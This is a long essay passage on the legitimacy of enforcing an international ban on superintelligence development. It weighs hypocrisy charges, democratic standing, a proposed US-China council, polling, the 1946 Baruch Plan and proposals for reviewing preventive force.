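Exempting allies from enforcement is harder to justify with AI than with nuclear weapons. A bomb in Israel's hands may well threaten the United States less than one in Iran's, because somebody has to decide to use it. But if State A fears an AI accident, an ally's training run is as dangerous to it as that of an equally careless enemy. If State A stopped State B and let its ally continue, it would seem worried about State B's power, whatever it said about safety.

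Whether favouritism counts against State A in law may depend on the role it claims. *Whataboutism in International Law* (2024), by the Israeli law professor Eliav Lieblich, argues that accusing the accuser is relevant only if the accuser owes the other side fairness, and that such duties generally come with public power. A householder who fights off one burglar has no duty to fight off every burglar in town, but a police officer who arrests only members of one family abuses the office. State A can therefore choose which threats to deal with if it claims only to be defending itself, but if it claims to be enforcing a rule on behalf of humanity, it has to apply that rule to its friends too.

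### Whether the charge has any effect

An enforcer may lose support over its hypocrisy even if the hypocrisy proves little. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested this in experiments published in *International Organization* in 2024. In August and September 2021, they gave 2,452 American adults two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government held refugees in violent and overcrowded camps. In the other, it secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. The researchers randomly chose Russia, Turkey or Germany as the offending country, and in each story the United States condemned its government and threatened to punish it.

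Some participants then read that the accused government had made no comment or had denied the charge. Others read that it had accused the United States of double standards and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its claims. Compared with no comment, a reply citing recent, similar American conduct reduced approval of the American position by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10. A reply citing similar conduct from the mid-twentieth century or earlier reduced them by 13 and 9 points. A reply about an unrelated issue, the torture of terrorism suspects, reduced approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions.

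The reply worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, though the results for Turkey were less consistent. Doubts about the American government's sincerity accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, and doubts about whether the United States was the right country to police others accounted for about an eighth.

In January 2022 Chow and Levin ran a second experiment, with 3,200 adults, in which the United States responded to the charge of hypocrisy. In the election story, no response made a significant difference, including the claim that American interference abroad had promoted democracy. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms recovered 11 points of the lost approval, and describing America's wider record of helping refugees recovered 8.

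A state that was building superintelligence while forbidding it would face the most damaging version of the charge, because its conduct would be both similar and current. Claiming that its own project was safer would resemble claiming that its own interference was democratic, which did not help in the experiments. But the participants were in no danger, and they might have cared much less about who stopped State B if they had believed it might kill them. They were also all Americans, whereas State A would need help from foreign governments.

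Research on nuclear disarmament deals with foreign governments more directly. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, weighed the arguments on both sides and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation. In a shorter version for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf considered possible links through security calculations, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He thought resentment at unfair treatment was the most powerful link. A government that feels cheated may refuse to support tighter inspections even though it strongly opposes another country getting the bomb. He expected the overall effect to be modest.

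Christopher Ford, a former American official, objected in New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that proliferation had on the whole got worse over two decades in which American and Russian arsenals shrank dramatically. In New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”* he added that American support for disarmament had improved the atmosphere at meetings without changing what governments did. A 2016 statistical study by Matthew Kroenig found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and other countries' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. Knopf answers that warhead numbers are the wrong measure, because other governments look for signs that the five intend to keep some weapons for good. That is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test, and Gartzke and Kroenig noted that few scholars had examined how governments'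 policies speed or slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

Some of this disagreement may come from people asking about different countries. Reif (2013) quotes a bipartisan American commission that doubted in 2009 whether American cuts would have any good effect on North Korea or Iran. The commission also warned that other countries might do less to support nonproliferation if the five took no further steps. Reif also finds it hard to believe that those countries would have extended the treaty in 1995 if the five had denied any duty to disarm.

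If the commission was right, State A might not persuade State B to cancel its run by giving up superintelligence itself, but it could make State C more willing to withhold the chips its factory can sell to State B. State C has less at stake than State B, so it is freer to act on its resentment of an unfair rule. Hypocrisy would then do the most harm to the mildest kind of enforcement, because a chip embargo needs many governments to cooperate, while an air strike needs very little cooperation.

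## Who is entitled to a say

State C might resent even a ban that treated every country alike, because it had no vote in making the rule. It would then be an excluded state, as State B is. State A could reply that it acts on more than its own authority, and could point to any of these:

- its own voters approve of the ban
- a coalition of democracies supports it
- most of the world's people want it, whatever their governments say
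- it serves everyone's interests, including State B's

State A may have only some of these. Its voters might support a ban that most people elsewhere oppose, and a ban could benefit people who dislike it.

### Votes at home and among allies

An election entitles State A's government to act for its voters, who would pay for a ban and might have to fight for it. But voters can only give their government rights they already have. If State A's citizens have a right to defend themselves against State B's training run, their government may do it for them, but a majority vote cannot create that right, just as the residents of one street cannot vote to close a shop in the next. Donald Trump won the 2024 US election with about 77 million votes, equal to less than 1% of the world's population, and people in Brazil and China had no vote.

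A coalition of democracies has a somewhat better claim, because several electorates have to agree and each can punish its government for a mistake. But the coalition still consults only its own people about something that will happen to others. In March 1999 NATO, an alliance of elected governments, began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, without the Security Council's authorisation. Two days later the Council rejected a draft resolution demanding a halt, by 12 votes to three. Seven of the 12 countries that voted against it were not in NATO. India, which had co-sponsored the draft, told the Council that representatives of half of humanity disagreed with the bombing.

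Both sides could claim wide support because NATO's defenders counted governments on the Council, while India counted people. India's figure also depended on letting China's unelected government speak for more than a billion people.

A coalition of democracies also has to decide who belongs. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, found that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, partly because it classifies India as an autocracy. A coalition that used V-Dem's list would represent only 28% of the world's people even if every democracy joined.

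### The all-affected principle

A group cannot vote on who its members are without already knowing who may vote. In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we draw electorates around territories and nations because people who live together usually affect one another's interests. If that is the reason, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, wherever they live. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle.

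Goodin argued that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome of a vote could affect, not only those whom the actual decision affects. Suppose State A's citizens vote on bombing State B's data centre and reject the idea. Nobody in State B is hurt, so the narrower reading would give nobody there a vote, though their lives depended on the result. Since voters can put almost anything on the agenda, Goodin concluded that in principle nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. He knew this was impractical and suggested that countries might instead limit what they do to outsiders, or compensate them.

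The principle fits superintelligence unusually well. If State B's run could kill everyone, it affects everyone, so State B's government is not entitled to decide alone. The interests at stake belong to people, so State B's people get a say in their own right, and their government gets one only as far as it represents them. But State A may not decide alone either, because its strike could kill State B's technicians and start a war that reached countries with no part in the dispute. Until the world has some way of voting, the principle does not settle who may act, since one state decides for everyone whether State A bombs the laboratory or lets State B go ahead.

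Equal votes may also be wrong when people have unequal amounts to lose. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Extinction would kill everyone, so their principle makes little difference to who should decide whether to build superintelligence. It matters more for the decision to strike, where the people who live beside the data centre would have a larger say than State A's voters.

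Nozick rejected the idea that being affected by a decision entitles someone to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, he wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, her answer matters greatly to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. State B could say the same of how it runs its power grid. This reply works for most of what countries do to one another, such as outcompeting a neighbour's farmers, but not for a serious risk of death, since the woman's choice threatens nobody's life. When there is such a risk, though, the outsiders' claim rests on their right not to be killed, and merely being affected adds little to it.

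### The all-subjected principle

The main rival, the all-subjected principle, is narrower. It entitles people to a say in the rules that an authority makes for them and enforces against them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl held that a democracy should give a vote to nearly every adult who has to obey its laws. French tax rates affect Germans, but under this principle only people subject to French tax law are entitled to a vote on them.

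This principle favours State B. Its training run may endanger State A's citizens, but State B is not giving them orders, so they have no claim to vote on the run. A ban orders State B's government to stop and subjects its people to sanctions, inspections and the threat of bombing, so both could demand a part in making it. State A's citizens might find it perverse that they must consult State B before stopping it when State B need not consult them before endangering them. They would still have whatever right of self-defence they had before, but they would lack the standing to call their ban a law for other people.

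Philosophers disagree about what counts as being subject to a rule. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce foreigners, since guards will use force on anyone who crosses without permission, and that foreigners should therefore have a say in them. David Miller replied in 2010 that coercion forces a person into a particular course of action, whereas a border only prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them many other options. On Miller's view, State B might not count as subject to a ban that covered only superintelligence. The draft treaty goes much further, because it would also deny non-parties the chips for ordinary AI and leave State B with few choices except joining.

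Either way, State A's rules for State C's factory bind engineers and managers who cannot vote in State A, so State C's people would have a good claim to be heard on those rules.

### Authority as a service

State A might admit that State B's people had no vote but say that they would be better off obeying anyway. The Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of authority along these lines in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, one person normally has authority over another if obeying would help the other person act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. This requires neither consent nor a vote. For example, a patient who wants to recover does better by taking the dose a good doctor prescribes than by guessing.

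State B's government has strong reasons not to kill its citizens. If it underestimates the danger because it wants the benefits, it might serve those reasons better by accepting State A's ban than by trusting its own scientists. The ban would then have authority over the government even though the government rejects it. Raz's test applies to each subject individually, so the answer may differ for State B's people. An engineer who cannot judge the whole project might do better by obeying the ban than by obeying her government, and she would then have a duty to stop work.

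The conditions are strict, though. The directive has to rest on reasons that already apply to the subject, so a limit that State A set partly to protect its own companies would fail. Authority also varies with knowledge. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by a government's rules on the safety of drugs, and State B could say the same if it employed the best safety researchers in the world. He later added that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to get right. Choosing a spouse is one such decision and choosing an economic policy may be another, but avoiding extinction is not. This would let State A forbid a truly dangerous training run but not tell State B how to power its cities.

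An asymmetrical ban would have much more trouble passing the test. State B also has reason to avoid living at another country's mercy, and obeying the ban would help put it in that position.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that good judgement does not give anyone a right to command. Someone who would save more for retirement by following an expert's instructions is foolish to ignore them, but the expert has no right to demand obedience. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz added that a government's authority depends on how it reaches its decisions as well as on how good they are. Otherwise a dictator with excellent advisers would have as much authority as an elected parliament.

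These objections are strong against a permanent regime and weaker against an emergency order. If a stranger shouts at me to get off a railway line, I should move without questioning his authority. But State A would have to be right about the danger, and Raz's test requires it to actually be the better judge, not just to believe that it is. As long as experts disagree about how dangerous ordinary training runs are, State B has no obvious reason to accept State A's word.

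### Rulers nobody elected

Suppose State B's ruler took power in a coup and jails anyone who criticises the AI project. International law treats his refusal to join the ban as State B's refusal. Morally, it counts for much less, because his people never allowed him to risk their lives. But they never appointed State A either, and the ruler's lack of authority does not entitle State A to decide for them.

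The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1980 that foreigners should usually presume some fit between a people and its government, because people may want to be rid of a tyrant and still not want outsiders to remove him. He made exceptions for cases such as massacre and enslavement. His critic David Luban replied that what looks from abroad like acceptance may only be fear. Luban is right that a dictator's survival does not prove the people's consent. Walzer's presumption is still a reason not to invade State B, but it is a weaker reason not to stop a single training run, since State A could do that by cyberattack without interfering in State B's politics.

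Anyone who dismisses a dictator's refusal to join a ban because he doesn't represent his people also has to dismiss his agreement. Plans for a ban depend heavily on the agreement of China, whose leaders govern 1.4 billion people and have never faced a competitive national election. Defenders of a treaty could reply that it needs only the consent of whoever controls the laboratories. That may be enough to make the treaty effective, but it would then be a deal among the powerful, and its defenders should not present it as the will of those countries' people.

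An elected government in State B could fairly claim to speak for its own people. If they had voted for the project after an open debate, State A could not say it was rescuing them from their rulers. But neither state's elections can authorise what it does to the other, whether that is State B putting State A's people at risk or State A imposing a ban on State B.

### A council of two

In the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and MIRI's summary says it will "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of those two. They choose the head of the technical body and set the budget by consensus, and each can veto the body's decisions. They may invite other parties to join a discussion, but not to vote.

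The case for this is mostly practical. The two countries have most of the capability, so no ban would work without them, and each would want a veto before letting the other's inspectors into its data centres. They may also have to act fast. If someone discovers a way to build dangerous AI with far less computation, the permitted size of a training run has to fall at once. The head of the technical body can lower it for thirty days in an emergency, after which the Council must approve the change. Each additional member with a veto could also block the change. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats, and say they have deliberately left open who should get them.

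There is also a moral argument for the arrangement, because the two states leading the AI race would bind themselves first and everyone else would be safer as a result. That might be enough to make it legitimate on Raz's test.

But suppose a smaller country such as Brazil signs, and one of its universities wants to train a model with 10²³ operations, a tenth of the permitted maximum. The university would have to give the technical body's staff access to all of its code and data. Then an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. American and Chinese laboratories would face the same procedure, but each of their governments would have its own inspector there.

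Washington and Beijing could also change the agreement later without asking Brazil. Amendments need the consensus of the Council, not of all the parties. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it. By signing, Brazil would therefore consent to whatever Washington and Beijing agreed next, and it could avoid those changes only by withdrawing and giving up its large chip clusters.

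That includes an agreement to loosen the ban. If the two governments decided that superintelligence had become safe enough, or that they would rather build it together, nobody else could stop them through the Council. They govern a little over a fifth of the world's people, and they have the most to gain from lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. This weakens the appeal to Raz, which depends on the Council judging the danger better than the states it ruled.

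A council of two may not be quick either, because two rivals who must agree can deadlock, most likely during a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does with nuclear safeguards, without becoming a party. Taiwan would then have duties under a body in which it has no vote, even though China has a veto there.

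The drafters say the Council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear inspections. That board has 35 members from every region, which shows that a body can have more than two members and still be small enough to act. The argument for starting with the United States and China is good, but it does not support leaving them in sole charge for decades, since few of the Council's decisions would be too urgent for others to vote on.

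### What governments ask for

Most governments have asked for a part in governing AI generally, and for more AI, rather than for a vote on banning superintelligence. As Chesterman puts it, many people in developing countries worry less about misuse than about "*missed* uses".

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi the following February. This position is hard to reconcile with any plan in which the United States enforces a global ban, because a government that accepts no outside authority over its own AI can hardly expect others to accept its authority over theirs.

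In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host, probably in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), Xi Jinping launched the organisation in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed AI partnerships that month with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. China has said since 2023 that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It would have to abandon that position to sit on a council that denied chips to non-parties.

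The United States has responded by organising its own coalition. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American one. The draft, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), read "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that each country may choose its own partners, and Kazakhstan had already joined both camps.

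Other governments have mostly asked for resources and a larger role:

- **India.** At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant access for all, especially in the Global South. India hosted the next summit, where more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits.
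- **Brazil.** As chair of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, it steered through a July 2025 statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate and develop the technology. President Lula said AI must not become a privilege of a few countries.
- **The African Union.** Its 2024 strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development. A declaration by African governments in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, data and skills.
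- **The Group of 77.** This bloc of 134 developing countries has pressed for fair regional representation in UN bodies on AI, and for money and training.

The UN has the nearest thing to a forum for all of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both exclude military AI, and the panel may not tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

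The lawyer Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall had both served on the UN body that called for wider participation. In the week of the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, they wrote in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) that the Dialogue offered something no club of powerful states could match, because "every country has a seat at the table". Yet even these defenders of inclusion thought that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and that a coalition should start without the United States and China if necessary. Their coalition would share evidence and set standards, but it would not attack countries that stayed out.

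Many of these appeals also serve the interests of the governments that make them. A world body in Shanghai would spread Chinese standards and help Chinese companies find customers, and Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models at about the time it launched the body. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, pointed out that China was promoting the body in June 2026 while the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" could use American models. India has a programme worth more than $1 billion to build its own AI industry and Brazil plans to spend about $4 billion on AI, so both would benefit from rules that preserved their access to chips.

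These governments can be self-interested and still have a claim to a vote, since most people vote partly for their own benefit. But judging by their record, self-interest would probably lead them to vote for wider access to AI. Anyone who wants the world's governments to approve a strict ban therefore has to consider that they might refuse.

### Washington and Beijing talk

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI without including anyone else. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for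 AI of any kind, so the talks are not specifically about the technology that a superintelligence ban would forbid.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the risks needed careful management but that he would resist measures that stifled the technology.

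Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed never to launch a major military operation on an AI's decision alone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported his view that American laboratories must keep their lead over China. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. Neither government announced a limit on training, so the talks fall far short of the council that MIRI's team envisions.

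They have still worried people elsewhere. After the September meeting, García Herrero concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither power intended to slow down and that the rest of the world was "not part of the conversation". After the Shenzhen meeting, which Vladimir Putin also attended, the columnist Gideon Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make smaller countries even more dependent.

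Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for wider coordination at the same Asia-Pacific meeting. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from accidents. He had met Xi the day before, and the Canadian account of that meeting promised closer cooperation but gave no mechanism or date. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either superpower alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

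For now, the rivalry gives smaller states some of that freedom. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes how both powers are courting Southeast Asia for AI partnerships, and a country disappointed by one can turn to the other. That freedom has limits. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that Washington moved days before the Shenzhen meeting to stop several countries from renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies. But if the two powers jointly enforced a ban, a country they both refused would have nowhere else to go. Excluded states therefore have reason to fear a US-China agreement as well as a race, even if the agreement made them safer.

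### What polls can show

State A might go over the heads of governments and appeal to public opinion. Several polls suggest that many people would support it, at least in rich countries:

| Where and when | Sample | What people supported |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 (Sentience Institute) | about 1,100 adults | 63% favoured banning AI smarter than humans |
| Britain, January 2025 (YouGov for ControlAI) | 2,344 adults | 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI |
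| United States, autumn 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 2,000 adults | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever |

In the last of these, only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign against superintelligence, so their wording is worth checking, though the results agree closely with one another. The wording matters because the 64% includes both people who want to wait for proof of safety and people who want a permanent ban, and these two groups would disagree as soon as a government claimed to have the proof.

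Surveys covering more countries have used vaguer questions. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 70% said AI needs regulation. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more enthusiastic about it than people in rich ones, so a ban might be less popular there. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These answers suggest that a council of the United States and China would consist of the two least trusted of the three.

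None of the three polls on a ban asked whether people would accept sanctions, sabotage or a risk of war to enforce one on a country that refused. A voter in Manchester can want Britain to ban superintelligence and still oppose bombing a laboratory in Asia. Even if that voter supported the bombing, their support could not settle what may be done to people in State B.

Polls in State B would be more useful if people there could answer freely. In experiments published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked people in China directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90% said yes. When the method hid each person's answer, support fell to between 50% and 70%. If State B's ruler has made AI a matter of national pride, a poll showing that his people love the project may be very weak evidence that they do.

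Even an honest poll does not establish consent, because to consent is to knowingly change what others may do to you, and people answering a survey do not expect to authorise anything. Polls are better evidence against a claim of consent than for one. A government could not easily claim that its people had accepted the risks of superintelligence if two-thirds of them told pollsters they wanted its development to stop.

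The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include leading AI researchers from the United States, Canada and China, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". It makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, but not for imposing it. This is defensible if building superintelligence endangers people, because people should need permission to impose a danger but not to avoid one. The argument is less convincing as a reason to force the ban on a country whose public has rejected it.

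The Statement also does not specify which public has to agree. If American voters came to support superintelligence, they would not be consenting for the people of India or Nigeria, who would face the same danger. The all-affected principle would require the agreement of the whole world's public, including people who cannot safely disagree with their governments, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to ask them.

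## Arrangements meant to make enforcement legitimate

Nobody can yet ask the whole world to consent to a ban, but many of State B's complaints concern the way State A enforces one. State A alone decides that the run is dangerous, it may keep what it forbids others to have, and it pays no compensation if it bombs the wrong laboratory. A better institution might remove those complaints even if State B never joined it. American officials tried to design such an institution for atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima.

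### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. The plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study from earlier that year, but Baruch added punishment for violations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules.

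Bernard Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Countries could still run research reactors and make radioactive tracers under licence.

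Ownership makes a violation much easier to recognise than inspection alone. If only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, an inspector who finds anyone else running one does not have to guess what the plant is for. The Commission later reported that nuclear fuel for peaceful uses and for bombs goes through the same steps until very late in production, so the purpose would have been hard to guess. The draft superintelligence treaty handles a similar ambiguity by presuming that any unauthorised run above its limit aims at superintelligence. That limit, 10²⁴ operations, is less secure than Baruch's because it is only an estimate of where danger might begin, whereas nobody could make an atomic bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium.

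Baruch wanted governments to agree on penalties in advance and apply them quickly. The offences included owning a bomb, separating material for one, seizing a plant from the Authority, and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any penalty against itself, and Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He worried about delay because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

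Baruch asked states to give up the veto only over promises they had made themselves. A state that broke its promise could hardly complain about the penalty, since it would have accepted the penalty when it signed. He did not say what would happen to a country that, like State B, never signed.

The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would keep them at first. Once the controls were working and the punishments were in place, it would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. The United States would eventually have been under the same ban as other countries, but it would presumably have had a large say in deciding when the controls were good enough.

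### The Soviet reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and controls afterwards. In a telegram from Moscow, the American ambassador, Smith (1946), summarised the Soviet draft as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, with the destruction of existing stocks. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The permanent members would be able to veto sanctions.

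The Soviet position then shifted somewhat. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

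Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the Commission's vote of 30 December, in which the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and Gromyko set out its objections there in February 1947. According to UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that:

- the plan aimed to secure a monopoly of atomic production for one country
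- it postponed the ban on atomic weapons until states had built a control system, which would take time
- the United States went on making bombs during the talks and used them to put pressure on others
- taking away the veto would violate the UN Charter, which requires the five permanent members to agree on sanctions

In March, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he added that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. The American delegate, Warren Austin, had already quoted the Commission's main answer to the Soviet plan, that a ban without inspection would not protect countries that obeyed it against countries that broke it.

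The complaint about the veto was mostly about consent. The Soviet Union had joined the UN on the understanding that the Security Council could not impose sanctions on it against its will, and most of the other members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. The Soviet Union could have given up its veto over atomic weapons by signing the American plan, but it had no duty to sign. Gromyko accepted that the inspectors could make some decisions by majority vote, so the dispute was narrower than it sounds. The complaint about interference was also about consent. The complaints about monopoly and delay were more about fairness, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs.

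All of these complaints also served a Soviet interest. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States had its own interests. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces, feared Soviet troops in Europe, and would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls.

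An objection can be sound even if it suits the government making it. A Soviet government with no secret programme would still have had reason to worry about the veto and the order of events. The United States could have addressed the second worry by halting bomb production when the talks began, or by putting its bombs under joint guard until the controls were ready. Stalin would probably have refused anyway, but other governments would have found it easier to see that he was refusing because he wanted a bomb. For the same reason, State A should make State B a fair offer even if it is sure that State B will reject it.

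### Preventive force with a review afterwards

Baruch was concerned with states that broke their promises. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, took on a harder case, in which one state attacks another to stop a harm that is neither happening nor imminent, whether or not the target has promised anything. Allen Buchanan is a philosopher and Robert Keohane a political scientist. They argued that such force is justified only under rules that hold governments to account both for attacking and for standing in the way. Their scheme has six steps:

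1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, which commits it to the rest of the procedure.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council. It has to show that someone is planning a wrongful act that would suddenly cause massive violations of human rights.
3. The Council debates the evidence and the alternatives, and votes. Supporters and opponents both put their reasons on record.
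4. If the attack goes ahead, an impartial commission later examines whether each side's claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
5. If the commission finds the attack unjustified, the attackers pay compensation and lose much of their say over any territory they have occupied. If it finds the attack justified, states that opposed it may have to help pay for rebuilding or keeping the peace.
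6. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own checks before and after.

Buchanan and Keohane anticipated two ways a powerful state might escape the penalties. It might refuse to pay, so they suggested that it deposit assets with a third party before attacking, as the United States and Iran did in 1981 to settle the hostage crisis. It might also veto the commission's findings. They proposed that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the commission as procedural, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

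A deposit would deter a dishonest attacker more than an honest one. Suppose State A must set aside $12 billion before it strikes State B's data centre. If State A sincerely fears extinction and sees a 10% chance that the commission will rule against it, it expects to lose $1.2 billion, which is trivial compared with what it thinks is at stake. If it has invented the danger to ruin a competitor and sees an 80% chance of exposure, it expects to lose $9.6 billion. But ruining a competitor in AI could easily be worth more than that, so the deposit would have to be much larger than the price of the data centre.

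The scheme gives the target less than Nozick's principle of compensation would, because it pays nothing for a justified attack.

### What the critics said

*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) reviews the many criticisms of the scheme. David Luban argued that any general rule allowing preventive war would allow too many wars, and that the institutions meant to restrain such wars do not exist. Others doubted that such institutions could restrain a strong state unless they had almost as much power as a world government.

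Buchanan replied that these worries are reasons for caution and do not prove that preventive war is always wrong. He thought powerful states would submit to the procedure because they need allies and credibility. There is some evidence for this. Buchanan and Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved. But the extra cost did not stop the United States from invading.

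The philosopher Steven Lee made a more basic objection in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005). Even good evidence that a state will commit aggression later does not make it liable to attack now, because it has not yet done anything to lose its protection. A fair procedure can improve the evidence, but it does not change the fact that State B has not yet committed aggression. The objection is strong if State A fears conquest but weaker if it fears an accident, because people may defend themselves against a danger that is nobody's fault.

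Banta himself objects that the scheme pays too little attention to what happens after the war. He imagines that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had gone through all the proper steps, and concludes that those steps would probably not have reduced the resulting harm enough to make the war proportionate. Iraqis would still have seen themselves as innocent and had little reason to trust the invaders' promises.

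A strike on a data centre is a much smaller undertaking than replacing a government, so Banta's argument applies to it less directly. But limited strikes can lead to much larger ones, as they did in Iran.

AI creates another problem that the 2004 scheme did not face. After the invasion of Iraq, searchers could look for the weapons, and their failure to find any was good evidence against the invaders. If State A stops a training run, the finished model never exists. Reviewers could measure the run, check whether State A had reported its intelligence honestly, and ask whether it had tried milder means, but they could not find out whether the model would have killed anyone. At most, they could conclude that State A's fear was reasonable, so the penalties would deter lying better than they would deter honest mistakes.

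The penalties for opponents have a worse flaw. They are meant to discourage governments from blocking a justified attack, but if governments blocked the attack on State B and the model then killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalize them. A government that opposes every attack therefore risks a penalty only if an attack goes ahead without its support and the reviewers approve of it.

### Going around the veto

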